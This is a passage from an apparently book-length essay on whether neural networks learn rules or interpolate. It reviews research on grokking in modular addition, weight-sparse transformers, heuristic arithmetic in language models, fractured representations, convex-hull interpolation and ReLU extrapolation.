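Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could look for the algorithm in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. Training went through three phases:

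- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fell, while restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting the training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from pass 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually moving from memorised answers to the algorithm, even on pairs it already got right.
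- **Cleanup, from pass 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The sum of squared weights dropped sharply, and so did test loss.

The network had therefore largely built the algorithm before it suddenly improved on new pairs. For 8,000 passes, the mechanism behind its answers changed while training loss and test loss both stayed roughly flat, so anyone tracking only the losses would have missed the change.

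### Why training can prefer an algorithm to a lookup table

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that training can favour an algorithm over an equally accurate lookup table because the algorithm needs smaller weights. The usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as the gap between the right answer's score and the others grows, so gradient descent keeps increasing the scores even after the network gets every training example right. Larger scores normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Together, the loss and weight decay favour whichever circuit produces a given score with the smaller weight norm. A lookup table needs a larger weight norm for each example it adds, whereas an algorithm that already handles new examples can keep the same weights.

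A linear model can illustrate the trade-off between learning a rule and memorising examples. Each label is +1 or −1. Every input has a shared feature equal to 0.2 times its label, and each training example also has a private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all other inputs. The model can fit n training examples exactly by learning the rule, with a weight of 5 on the shared feature, or by memorising the examples, with a weight of +1 or −1 on each private feature to match its label. The squared norm of the weights is 25 for the rule and n for memorisation. The exact fit with the smallest norm combines the two, and the rule supplies a fraction n/(n + 25) of each training output. That fraction is 17% with 5 examples, 50% with 25 and 98% with 1,000. On a new input, all the private features are zero, so only the rule contributes to the output.

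Varma and colleagues also predicted a critical dataset size at which memorising and generalising are equally efficient, and this led them to two behaviours that they believe nobody had reported before. When they took a network that had already generalised and continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size, its test accuracy collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". Near the critical size, they found networks that generalised late and only partly, in one case reaching 83% test accuracy. Successful predictions like these are better evidence for the team's explanation of grokking than its fit to behaviour that was already known.

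The type of penalty also matters. If the penalty in the linear example is the sum of the absolute weights, the rule's penalty is 5 and the lookup table's is still n. The exact fit with the smallest penalty is then pure memorisation with fewer than five examples and the pure rule with more than five. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) study this difference for regression with many features in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the last small reduction in training error improves predictions on new data more when the penalty is closer to a sum of absolute values and when the true relationship involves fewer features. With a sum of squares, that last reduction brings no such improvement, and it makes predictions on new data worse if the labels are noisy. They also construct a family of norms for which a small change in the penalty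 moves the solution from recovering the true weights to doing no better than always predicting zero, even though training error is negligible in both cases.

This may still be compatible with the weight-norm explanation, even though weight decay penalises squares, because the layers of a network multiply weights together, which changes the effective penalty. If a coefficient b is the product of two weights u and v, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|b|, so a penalty on the squared weights acts on b like a penalty on its absolute value. Kur and colleagues tested simple networks built from such products, varying the starting weights rather than the decay, and found the pattern they had predicted. For transformers that learn modular arithmetic, their evidence is only qualitative. Nanda and colleagues' network has a sparse solution in the sense that it used 5 of 56 possible frequencies.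 However, the theorems do not cover transformers, and Kur and colleagues leave open which kind of sparsity matters there.

A falling weight norm is also not necessary for generalisation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm rose throughout training. Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay either, although in their other experiments adding it more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without some form of regularisation. Lower norm is one well-supported reason why training can favour an algorithm, but there must sometimes be other reasons.

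### The step that modular addition refutes

Modular addition is a counterexample to the second step of Elton's argument, that a network interpolates locally if it fits its training data exactly and still generalises. Nanda and colleagues' network does both, but it applies one formula to all 12,769 pairs. Local interpolation between the raw inputs could not solve the task. The training pairs most like 5 + 4 share one number with it in the same place, such as 5 + 3 or 6 + 4, and every such pair has a different answer from 5 + 4, so a vote among them would always be wrong.

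The formulas for the position of a sum and for the scores do not refer to any training pair, and the network kept working when such formulas replaced most of its neurons. This counts against the view that the network interpolates on the circles, where it has arranged the numbers in a helpful way. Elton's argument also depends on a contrast between local interpolation and rules, and calling this computation local interpolation would remove that contrast.

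Elton's claim that a short list of rules cannot describe how a network produces its outputs depends on the network interpolating locally, so it fails for this network too. The result does not refute two other parts of his argument. A network that did fit its data only locally would still lack the general rule, and modular addition cannot test what happens outside the training range, because the network has no symbol for a number above 112. One counterexample also does not show how common local interpolation is in other networks.

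### The same identities in a network that draws letters

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the algorithm in a very different system, a one-layer diffusion model they trained to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two handwritten letters and had to draw the letter for their sum, starting from random noise.

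When each letter had one fixed picture, the model grokked. The attention layer held sines and cosines of the separate inputs at four frequencies, and the next layer held their products. The trigonometric identities accounted for 87–96% of the variation along the directions that should represent the sum. The evidence for this circuit is weaker than in Nanda and colleagues' work because it comes mainly from measuring activations, without comparable ablations. The test was also smaller, with only about 28 distinct sums new to the model, because the team held out a tenth of the pairs and treated a + b and b + a as one pair.

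With 256 pictures of each letter, the original design failed to generalise, even when the team made it wider. It reached 94% accuracy on new pairs after they added a layer before attention. This layer sorted the varied pictures into clearer groups by letter. A network that has to find an algorithm in realistic inputs may therefore first need to turn them into something like symbols.

Kim and colleagues also found that the model, which drew each letter in 50 steps, did the arithmetic early. If they replaced the unfinished drawing with a noisy picture of a wrong letter during the first steps, the model could still correct it. If they did so at step 20 or later, the model never corrected the letter and only cleaned it up. The periodic structure in its activations broke down at about the same point. The addition algorithm therefore explains which letter the model chooses, but explains little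 about how it draws the strokes.

### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Modular addition has a known mathematical structure, which helped researchers recognise the network's solution. Most tasks have no such known structure, and an ordinary network spreads its computation over so many connections that circuits are hard to trace. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by changing how networks train. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

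The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other component at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary "dense" models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

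A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and the full model did so. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict mistakes that the summary "it matches brackets" would not suggest.

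Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

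*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main findings of Gao and colleagues, but also presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the models' true computations. The search accepts any set of components that can do the task, so it can find one that does the task differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues admit that freezing components at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. This objection applies less to the bracket circuit than to the others, because predictions based on it held in the full model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises a related concern about larger models, with about 416 million parameters, that predict steps in computer-checked proofs.

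Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A weight counted as interpretable if the rule also worked reliably on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule.

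Limiting activations may handicap a network less than limiting weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active for any token. It predicted text only as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons per layer. Given a sentence about a hungry boy called Jack who "went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. They responded to such things as a character's hunger and the words "something" and "to". In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons did as well, and the median was 12. However, a circuit for one prediction is much narrower than an algorithm that covers every case of a task.

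### Small tasks and special training

One objection to this evidence is that researchers found simple rules because they chose tasks that have them. Modular addition, like Lillicrap and Kording's noughts and crosses, has a short, perfect solution, so we can infer little from success there about networks that recognise objects or hold conversations. Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. Their analysis took a lot of manual work on a single circuit, and they expect larger models to use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

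The objection limits how far the result extends, but one clear exception still refutes Elton's general inference. A network may also fail to learn a simple rule in the data. Power and colleagues trained a network on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which fits on one line, and it only memorised the training examples, even when given 95% of the table.

A hospital could train a sparse version of the vertebra network and perhaps learn whether that version uses the ribs or the kidneys, but the dense network already in use might do something else. Gao and colleagues have a preliminary remedy called bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with maps that translate each layer's activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model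 became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

Reading circuits directly from a dense model's weights is less promising. A 2026 note in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication by Anthropic researchers, finds that an ordinary transformer has both helpful and harmful effective connections at every size. The largest connections can therefore mislead a reader, and important ones may be small. The note also reports that removing the least effective 70% of these connections barely changes the model's loss, so much of the apparent complexity may be unnecessary. But it is not clear that what remains would be simple. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

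## The view that networks hold many partial and overlapping rules

A network might contain readable rules but no single rule for each skill. Each rule would cover only some inputs, several would apply to any one input, and their effects would add up to the answer. The network's behaviour could then look like one general ability. The best-studied example is ordinary arithmetic in language models. These models picked up arithmetic while learning to predict text, whereas the modular addition network was trained only on sums.

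### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) asks whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by recalling memorised answers, and concludes that they do neither. It studies four openly available models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. The models read each number as a single token, so they do not receive its digits separately, unlike a person working on paper.

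To find the components used for arithmetic, the team used activation patching. They overwrote one component's activation at a time with its value from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards that prompt's answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. The model kept about 96% of its performance when everything outside this circuit was fixed at its average activation. Patching single neurons narrowed the circuit to about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, which were enough for any one operation.

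The team then plotted how strongly each of these 3,200 neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many plots showed patterns that are easy to describe.

| Type of rule | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The second number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The result has 5 as its tens digit |
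| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, which in subtraction promotes the answer 0 |
| Several results | The result of a division is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons directly raise the scores of answers that match a pattern. Others respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem and pass information to later layers. A single neuron rarely identifies the answer, but a few together can. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result with 5 as its tens digit, and a third to every result ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

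They could assign at least one type to 91% of the important neurons, but the standard was fairly loose. A label counted if at least 60% of the prompts it covered were among those the neuron contributed to most, so it could be wrong about up to 40% of them.

Ablation provides better evidence. When the team silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts covered by that type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Overlapping rules would produce this kind of partial loss, because the remaining rules would still make the right answer more likely. For each prompt, the team also selected neurons from all the types that applied to it. Silencing 25 of these per layer in Pythia-6.9B brought accuracy close to zero, while silencing 25 randomly chosen heuristic neurons per layer did much less damage. The result was similar at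 every stage of training they examined, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Pythia therefore seems to have built up its rules gradually, without the change of mechanism that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition.

The rules do not work perfectly. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues found that the prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from too few rules applying. The total amount that these neurons added to the score of the correct answer differed slightly between the two groups. Predicting a mistake would therefore require knowing how strongly each neuron responds as well as which rules apply.

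### Addition as rotation in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that the models add by rotation, as the modular addition network does. In their account, a model represents a number a with nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

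The first value places the number on a line, and each pair of values after it places the number on a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle with T = 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd and even numbers.

To test this, they changed the first number in an addition prompt to GPT-J and then inserted the original number's activation, which raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-value approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. At the final position, the model's activations matched the helix for the sum a + b. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 appear to build that helix, and later layers turn it into an answer.

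Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into a third, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses trigonometric identities there. The helix was also a worse approximation than the standard compression on three of their five other tasks, including whole-number division.

The two accounts are more compatible than they appear, because a neuron that responds to a position on a circle can look like a heuristic. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(s − 8)/10), where s is the sum, and activates only when this exceeds 0.9. The value is 1 if s ends in 8 and 0.81 if it ends in 7 or 9, so the neuron activates only for sums that end in 8. One team would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic and the other as part of the T = 10 component. The teams also concentrated on different stages of the computation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons from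 about layer 17 onwards, where the helix for the sum is nearly complete. Many of their heuristics may therefore describe how the model reads out a sum that earlier layers have represented.

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also combine the two ideas to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates from the rough sizes of the numbers that the answer is near 92. Another handles the last digit. It includes what a review of the paper describes as a "lookup table" feature, which responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Neither path gives the right answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar split, in which slowly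 repeating features approximate the size of the answer and quickly repeating ones determine properties such as whether it is odd or even.

The accounts still differ over whether models add mainly through one representation of the sum or through several independent mechanisms, though neither team rules out a mixture. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that rotation may be one method among several, and they found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues accept the periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* concludes more generally that unifying mechanisms and cruder heuristics coexist in one model, so it makes more sense to ask which of them handle a particular task than to classify the whole model. All of this applies to numbers that fit into one token.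 Models that split numbers into digits also need a way to combine the digits.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Both arithmetic studies are limited because each team mainly developed and tested its own explanation. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared several explanations on one task. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which of two lengths or weights is larger. A sound method is to convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them. A cruder method is to weigh up two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

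The models made most of their mistakes when the two quantities were close. A model that converted units slightly inaccurately would also fail on close comparisons, so this alone does not decide between the explanations. The team therefore fitted simple linear formulas, each using different information, to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In "close" comparisons, the quantities differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

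| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two quantities | 69% | 2% |
| Size of each quantity in a common unit, in coarse steps | 71% | 3% |
| Exact ratio of the numbers and exact ratio of the units | 71% | 6% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

Two yes-or-no cues predicted the model's preferences far better than the correct answer did. They also explain why its errors are systematic. The cues are identical for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", so a model that used only these cues would answer both the same way and get one wrong.

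Sasaki and colleagues then intervened on the models. They searched for directions in the activations that represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, copied each from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as the new combination implied. This worked more often than the same procedure applied to the sizes in a common unit or to the original numbers and units. However, they calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences exactly, which is a correct way to compare quantities. The intervention therefore supports the claim that the models keep the two differences separate, but the evidence that the models use them crudely comes from the formulas. The team also say they compared only the explanations they thought of and cannot exclude others.

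### Two networks that draw the same skull

A language model may do arithmetic with a patchwork of partial rules because the task is hard or the model is small. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that the usual way of training is itself a cause. Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produces the picture. Each neuron's activation at every position can be displayed as an image too.

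One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose parents from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew the chosen images to produce the next set. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, which it did almost perfectly.

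In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons shape the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output. The team also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes one eye, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any part of a face.

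They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces. For example, to compute y = 3x², one model squares x and multiplies by a single weight of 3, while another uses one weight of 3 for negative x and a separate weight of 3 for positive x. Their outputs are identical, but if someone raises one weight to 4, the first curve stays symmetric and the second becomes lopsided. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a picture also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and little interference between mechanisms.

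The team found the same contrast when they examined combinations of neurons and when they changed many weights at once. They ran these checks because a network can spread a tidy feature over many neurons, so single neurons might look disordered even when the feature is not. The contrast also appeared in two more pictures and in networks built from ReLU neurons.

Kumar and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Symmetry appeared among the skull picture's ancestors long before any of them resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it, so the order of discovery may matter more than the algorithm. In earlier work, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it was used to match a given picture. They do not claim that gradient descent always fractures what it learns, and they describe the pictures as a toy domain.

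A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, perhaps most importantly because it is never given new inputs. Every pixel of the skull was in the training data, so a network could draw the two halves separately without any disadvantage. The modular addition network, however, was tested on sums it had not been trained on, and weight decay favoured a shared method. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network that learned to draw very many skulls would end up with a single mechanism for symmetry.

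Their evidence from large models is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time it was asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed when the list contained words. These failures fit the hypothesis but do not establish it, because a single adding mechanism would also fail on animals if the counts it received were poorly encoded. GPT-4 no longer made the counting error. The separate mechanisms may have merged, or more data may have filled the gaps between them, and Kumar and colleagues point out that correct answers cannot show which happened.

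### Training for regular representations

If training is the cause, a different kind of training might be the remedy. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network, the "unified factored organiser", which compresses the main network's activations to as few as two numbers and then tries to rebuild them. The main network trains on a combined loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

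This rewards the main network for activations with simple, repeated patterns. The organiser learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. If it also learned from the irregular ones, it would adapt to them, and the pressure on the main network to make them more regular would fade.

With this addition, gradient descent produced networks that draw a butterfly using neurons that are visibly more symmetric. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, the results show that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions than it usually does, without an evolutionary search guided by people.

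A second experiment used the modular division task on which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. With weight decay alone, the median network needed 98,000 training steps to get 99% of new problems right. Adding the most effective organiser reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the organiser reduced the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight networks did not generalise within the time allowed. Some of the benefit may come from compression of any kind, since in one version an organiser with fixed random weights reduced the figure to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for the trained one.

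Modular division has a regular solution, so it is a favourable test of a method that rewards regularity. The experiments measured how soon the networks generalised, but did not test whether people could explain the networks more easily. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large models.

Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence about current language models mixed. Researchers have found orderly curves in the activations that represent days of the week, colours and counting. But Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data are scarce. If so, the same model could be easy to explain on one subject and hard to explain on another.

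### Long descriptions with narrow parts

On this view, a network can be described, but the description is long and each part covers a narrow range of inputs. The rules resemble the straight segments through the parabola readings, each with its own equation, except that the rules overlap and their effects add up. Unlike a nearest-neighbour method, they do not refer to individual training examples. Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 neurons for addition, where a lookup table would need 90,601 sums, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 300. At ten words per neuron, a list of their rules would run to 32,000 words. That is far shorter than a list of the model's eight billion parameters but far longer than the instructions for adding on paper. The list would still leave out how strongly each neuron responds.

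Fracture also makes networks harder to interpret. If a model counts pencils with one mechanism and chickens with another, a faithful account of the first does not explain the second, even though "it adds up the items" summarises both. A researcher who studies only pencils would have no reason to suspect that the account is incomplete. Sheppard and colleagues argue that when researchers fail to find a neat description, they tend to blame their tools, though the network may have learned only a jumble of heuristics. They also warn that a representation can be hard to read and still be well organised.

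The vertebra network could then use both the ribs and the kidneys, along with the curve of the spine and the position of the pelvis, with each cue adding something to the score of one bone or another. Covering the ribs in a test image might barely move the mark, because the other cues would still give the same bone the highest score. To predict where the network would place the mark in a patient without twelfth ribs, a doctor would need to know the relative strengths of all these cues.

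## Whether predictions on new inputs are interpolation at all

A doctor who knew the strength of every cue in the vertebra network would still need to know whether the cues work on a patient unlike any in the training set. Hasson and colleagues expect good predictions only inside the zone that the training examples span, and Elton concludes that networks without the general rule can't extrapolate beyond their training distribution. Balestriero and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that networks extrapolate on nearly every new input, including the ones they get right. The two sides disagree partly about where the boundary of the training data lies.

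### The convex hull in many dimensions

For Balestriero and colleagues, a prediction is interpolation only if the new input is a weighted average of training inputs. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. With a single input value, this condition is easy to satisfy, because the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. Each additional value gives the input another way to fall outside the hull. If inputs have 100 independent values and there are 100 training examples, any one value of a new input lies within its training range 98% of the time, but all 100 do so only 13.5% of the time. The chance of lying in the hull is lower still, because the hull is smaller than the box that these ranges form.

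Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. In their version, as d grows, the probability that the new point lies inside the hull tends to

1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d

For 100 dimensions the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points.

The second half of this statement is right, but the first half greatly understates the number of points needed. If a new point x is a weighted average of training points, at least one of them must reach as far from the centre as x does, measured in x's own direction. The positions of x for which a given training point does so form a smaller ball, whose diameter runs from the centre to that training point. Its radius is at most half that of the full ball, so it fills at most 1/2^d of the volume. N training points therefore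 cover at most N/2^d of the ball between them:

P(new point inside hull) ≤ N/2^d

With 11 trillion points in 100 dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their convex hull is below one in 100 quadrillion. An even chance would take at least 2⁹⁹ points, about 6 × 10²⁹. The threshold of 2^(d/2)/d is instead roughly how many points one can draw before at least one of them is likely to fall inside the hull of the others. This correction strengthens the case made by Balestriero and colleagues.

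Real photographs do not fill a ball evenly, though. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and realistic images may have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this reduces the number of data points needed for interpolation, using artificial data on a curve that bends through many dimensions. A single number fixes a position on the curve, but the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, adding unused dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

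They then tested real images. As they kept more pixels from the centre of each image, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially and became negligible long before they reached the full image. They also tested a learned space, the 512 activations that an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet computes for each image. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull for random subsets of these activations.

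| Test images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Almost no new photographs are inside the convex hull of the training set when 30 activations are used, though 14% of the digits are, give or take 12 points. All these figures are upper limits for the full space, because a point inside the hull in 512 dimensions is also inside it in any 30 of them. Training did not bring new photographs into the hull. With a random linear projection to 30 numbers in place of the network, 22% of the ImageNet test images were inside.

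### Outside the hull but close to the data

A point can be outside the convex hull of the training data and still be very close to that data. Suppose 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a new point lies on the circle midway between two neighbours. The new point is outside the hull because the straight line between the neighbours passes inside the circle, but it is outside by only about five millionths. Averaging the two neighbours' outputs would give a good prediction for any reasonably smooth function. This would be interpolation locally, but extrapolation in the convex-hull sense.

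FaceNet, the face-recognition network that Hasson and colleagues use as their main example, shows that the answer depends on the definition of interpolation. It represents each face as 128 numbers, scaled so that every face lies on the surface of a sphere. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so a new face can't lie in the convex hull of the training faces unless it coincides with one of them. The claim that "almost any face falls between known faces" is therefore false if "between" means inside the convex hull, though it may well be true if it means close to known faces along the sphere.

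*Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) finds test images outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional learned space, and calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited". It also reports that two images can be close in pixels and far apart in the learned space, or the reverse. So an image that is far from the training data in pixels could be near it in the space the network has learned. Balestriero and colleagues themselves ask for geometric definitions that track generalisation better than the hull does.

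Yousefzadeh also argues that a model needs spare parameters for training to shape what it does outside the hull. In the parabola example, the five noisy readings fully determine the fourth-degree polynomial through them, which predicts 24.5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Adding any multiple of x(x² − 1)(x² − 4) leaves the fit unchanged, because this term is zero at all five readings. The term equals 120 at x = 3, so the new fifth-degree curve can take any value there. Adding −0.13 times the term gives roughly the right answer, and adding the whole term gives 144.5. Extra parameters therefore make good extrapolation possible, but something about the training other than the readings has to select it, as Yousefzadeh also concludes.

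The hull results do refute the idea that networks predict well only on weighted averages of their training inputs. They also show a problem with Elton's warning light, which would come on whenever an input falls outside the hull. Based on the table, a light that used 10 activations would come on for up to one in ten ordinary photographs, and one that used 30 would come on for nearly all of them. Elton suggested reducing the number of dimensions first, but this can hide the fact that an input is outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner of the cube is outside the hull of all the others, but the drawings placed many corners in among the rest.

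A nearest-neighbour classifier interpolates locally, and it gives an answer for every possible input, inside or outside the convex hull of the training data. Counting how many test images fall outside the hull therefore can't show whether a network classifies images by a rule or by their resemblance to training examples.

### What ReLU networks do far from their data

It is more informative to ask what a network predicts for inputs far from its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution (the region that training inputs can come from). By this definition, predicting in a gap in the middle of the data is extrapolation, even though the gap is inside the data's convex hull.

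Take a ReLU network with one input and one middle layer:

f(x) = c + Σᵢ cᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each neuron switches on or off at a single point, x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. To the right of the last of these points, each neuron either stays at zero or rises linearly, so their sum is also linear. The same is true to the left of the first point. With more inputs or layers, the output still eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin.

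This follows from the design of the network, but the last switch could in principle be very far away. Xu and colleagues show that it usually isn't. They prove that for an extremely wide network with one middle layer, trained in the lazy regime where the kernel stays fixed, the slope along any direction approaches a constant, coming within ε of it at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to these predictions always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

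A ReLU network trained on a sine wave between −5 and 5 therefore has to fail further out, as the network of Hasson and colleagues did, because a straight line cannot follow a wave. Over many cycles, the best-fitting line is flat at zero, which captures none of the wave's variation. The failure comes from the shape of the neurons, so it would occur whatever the network had computed between −5 and 5. Xu and colleagues saw similar failures with quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

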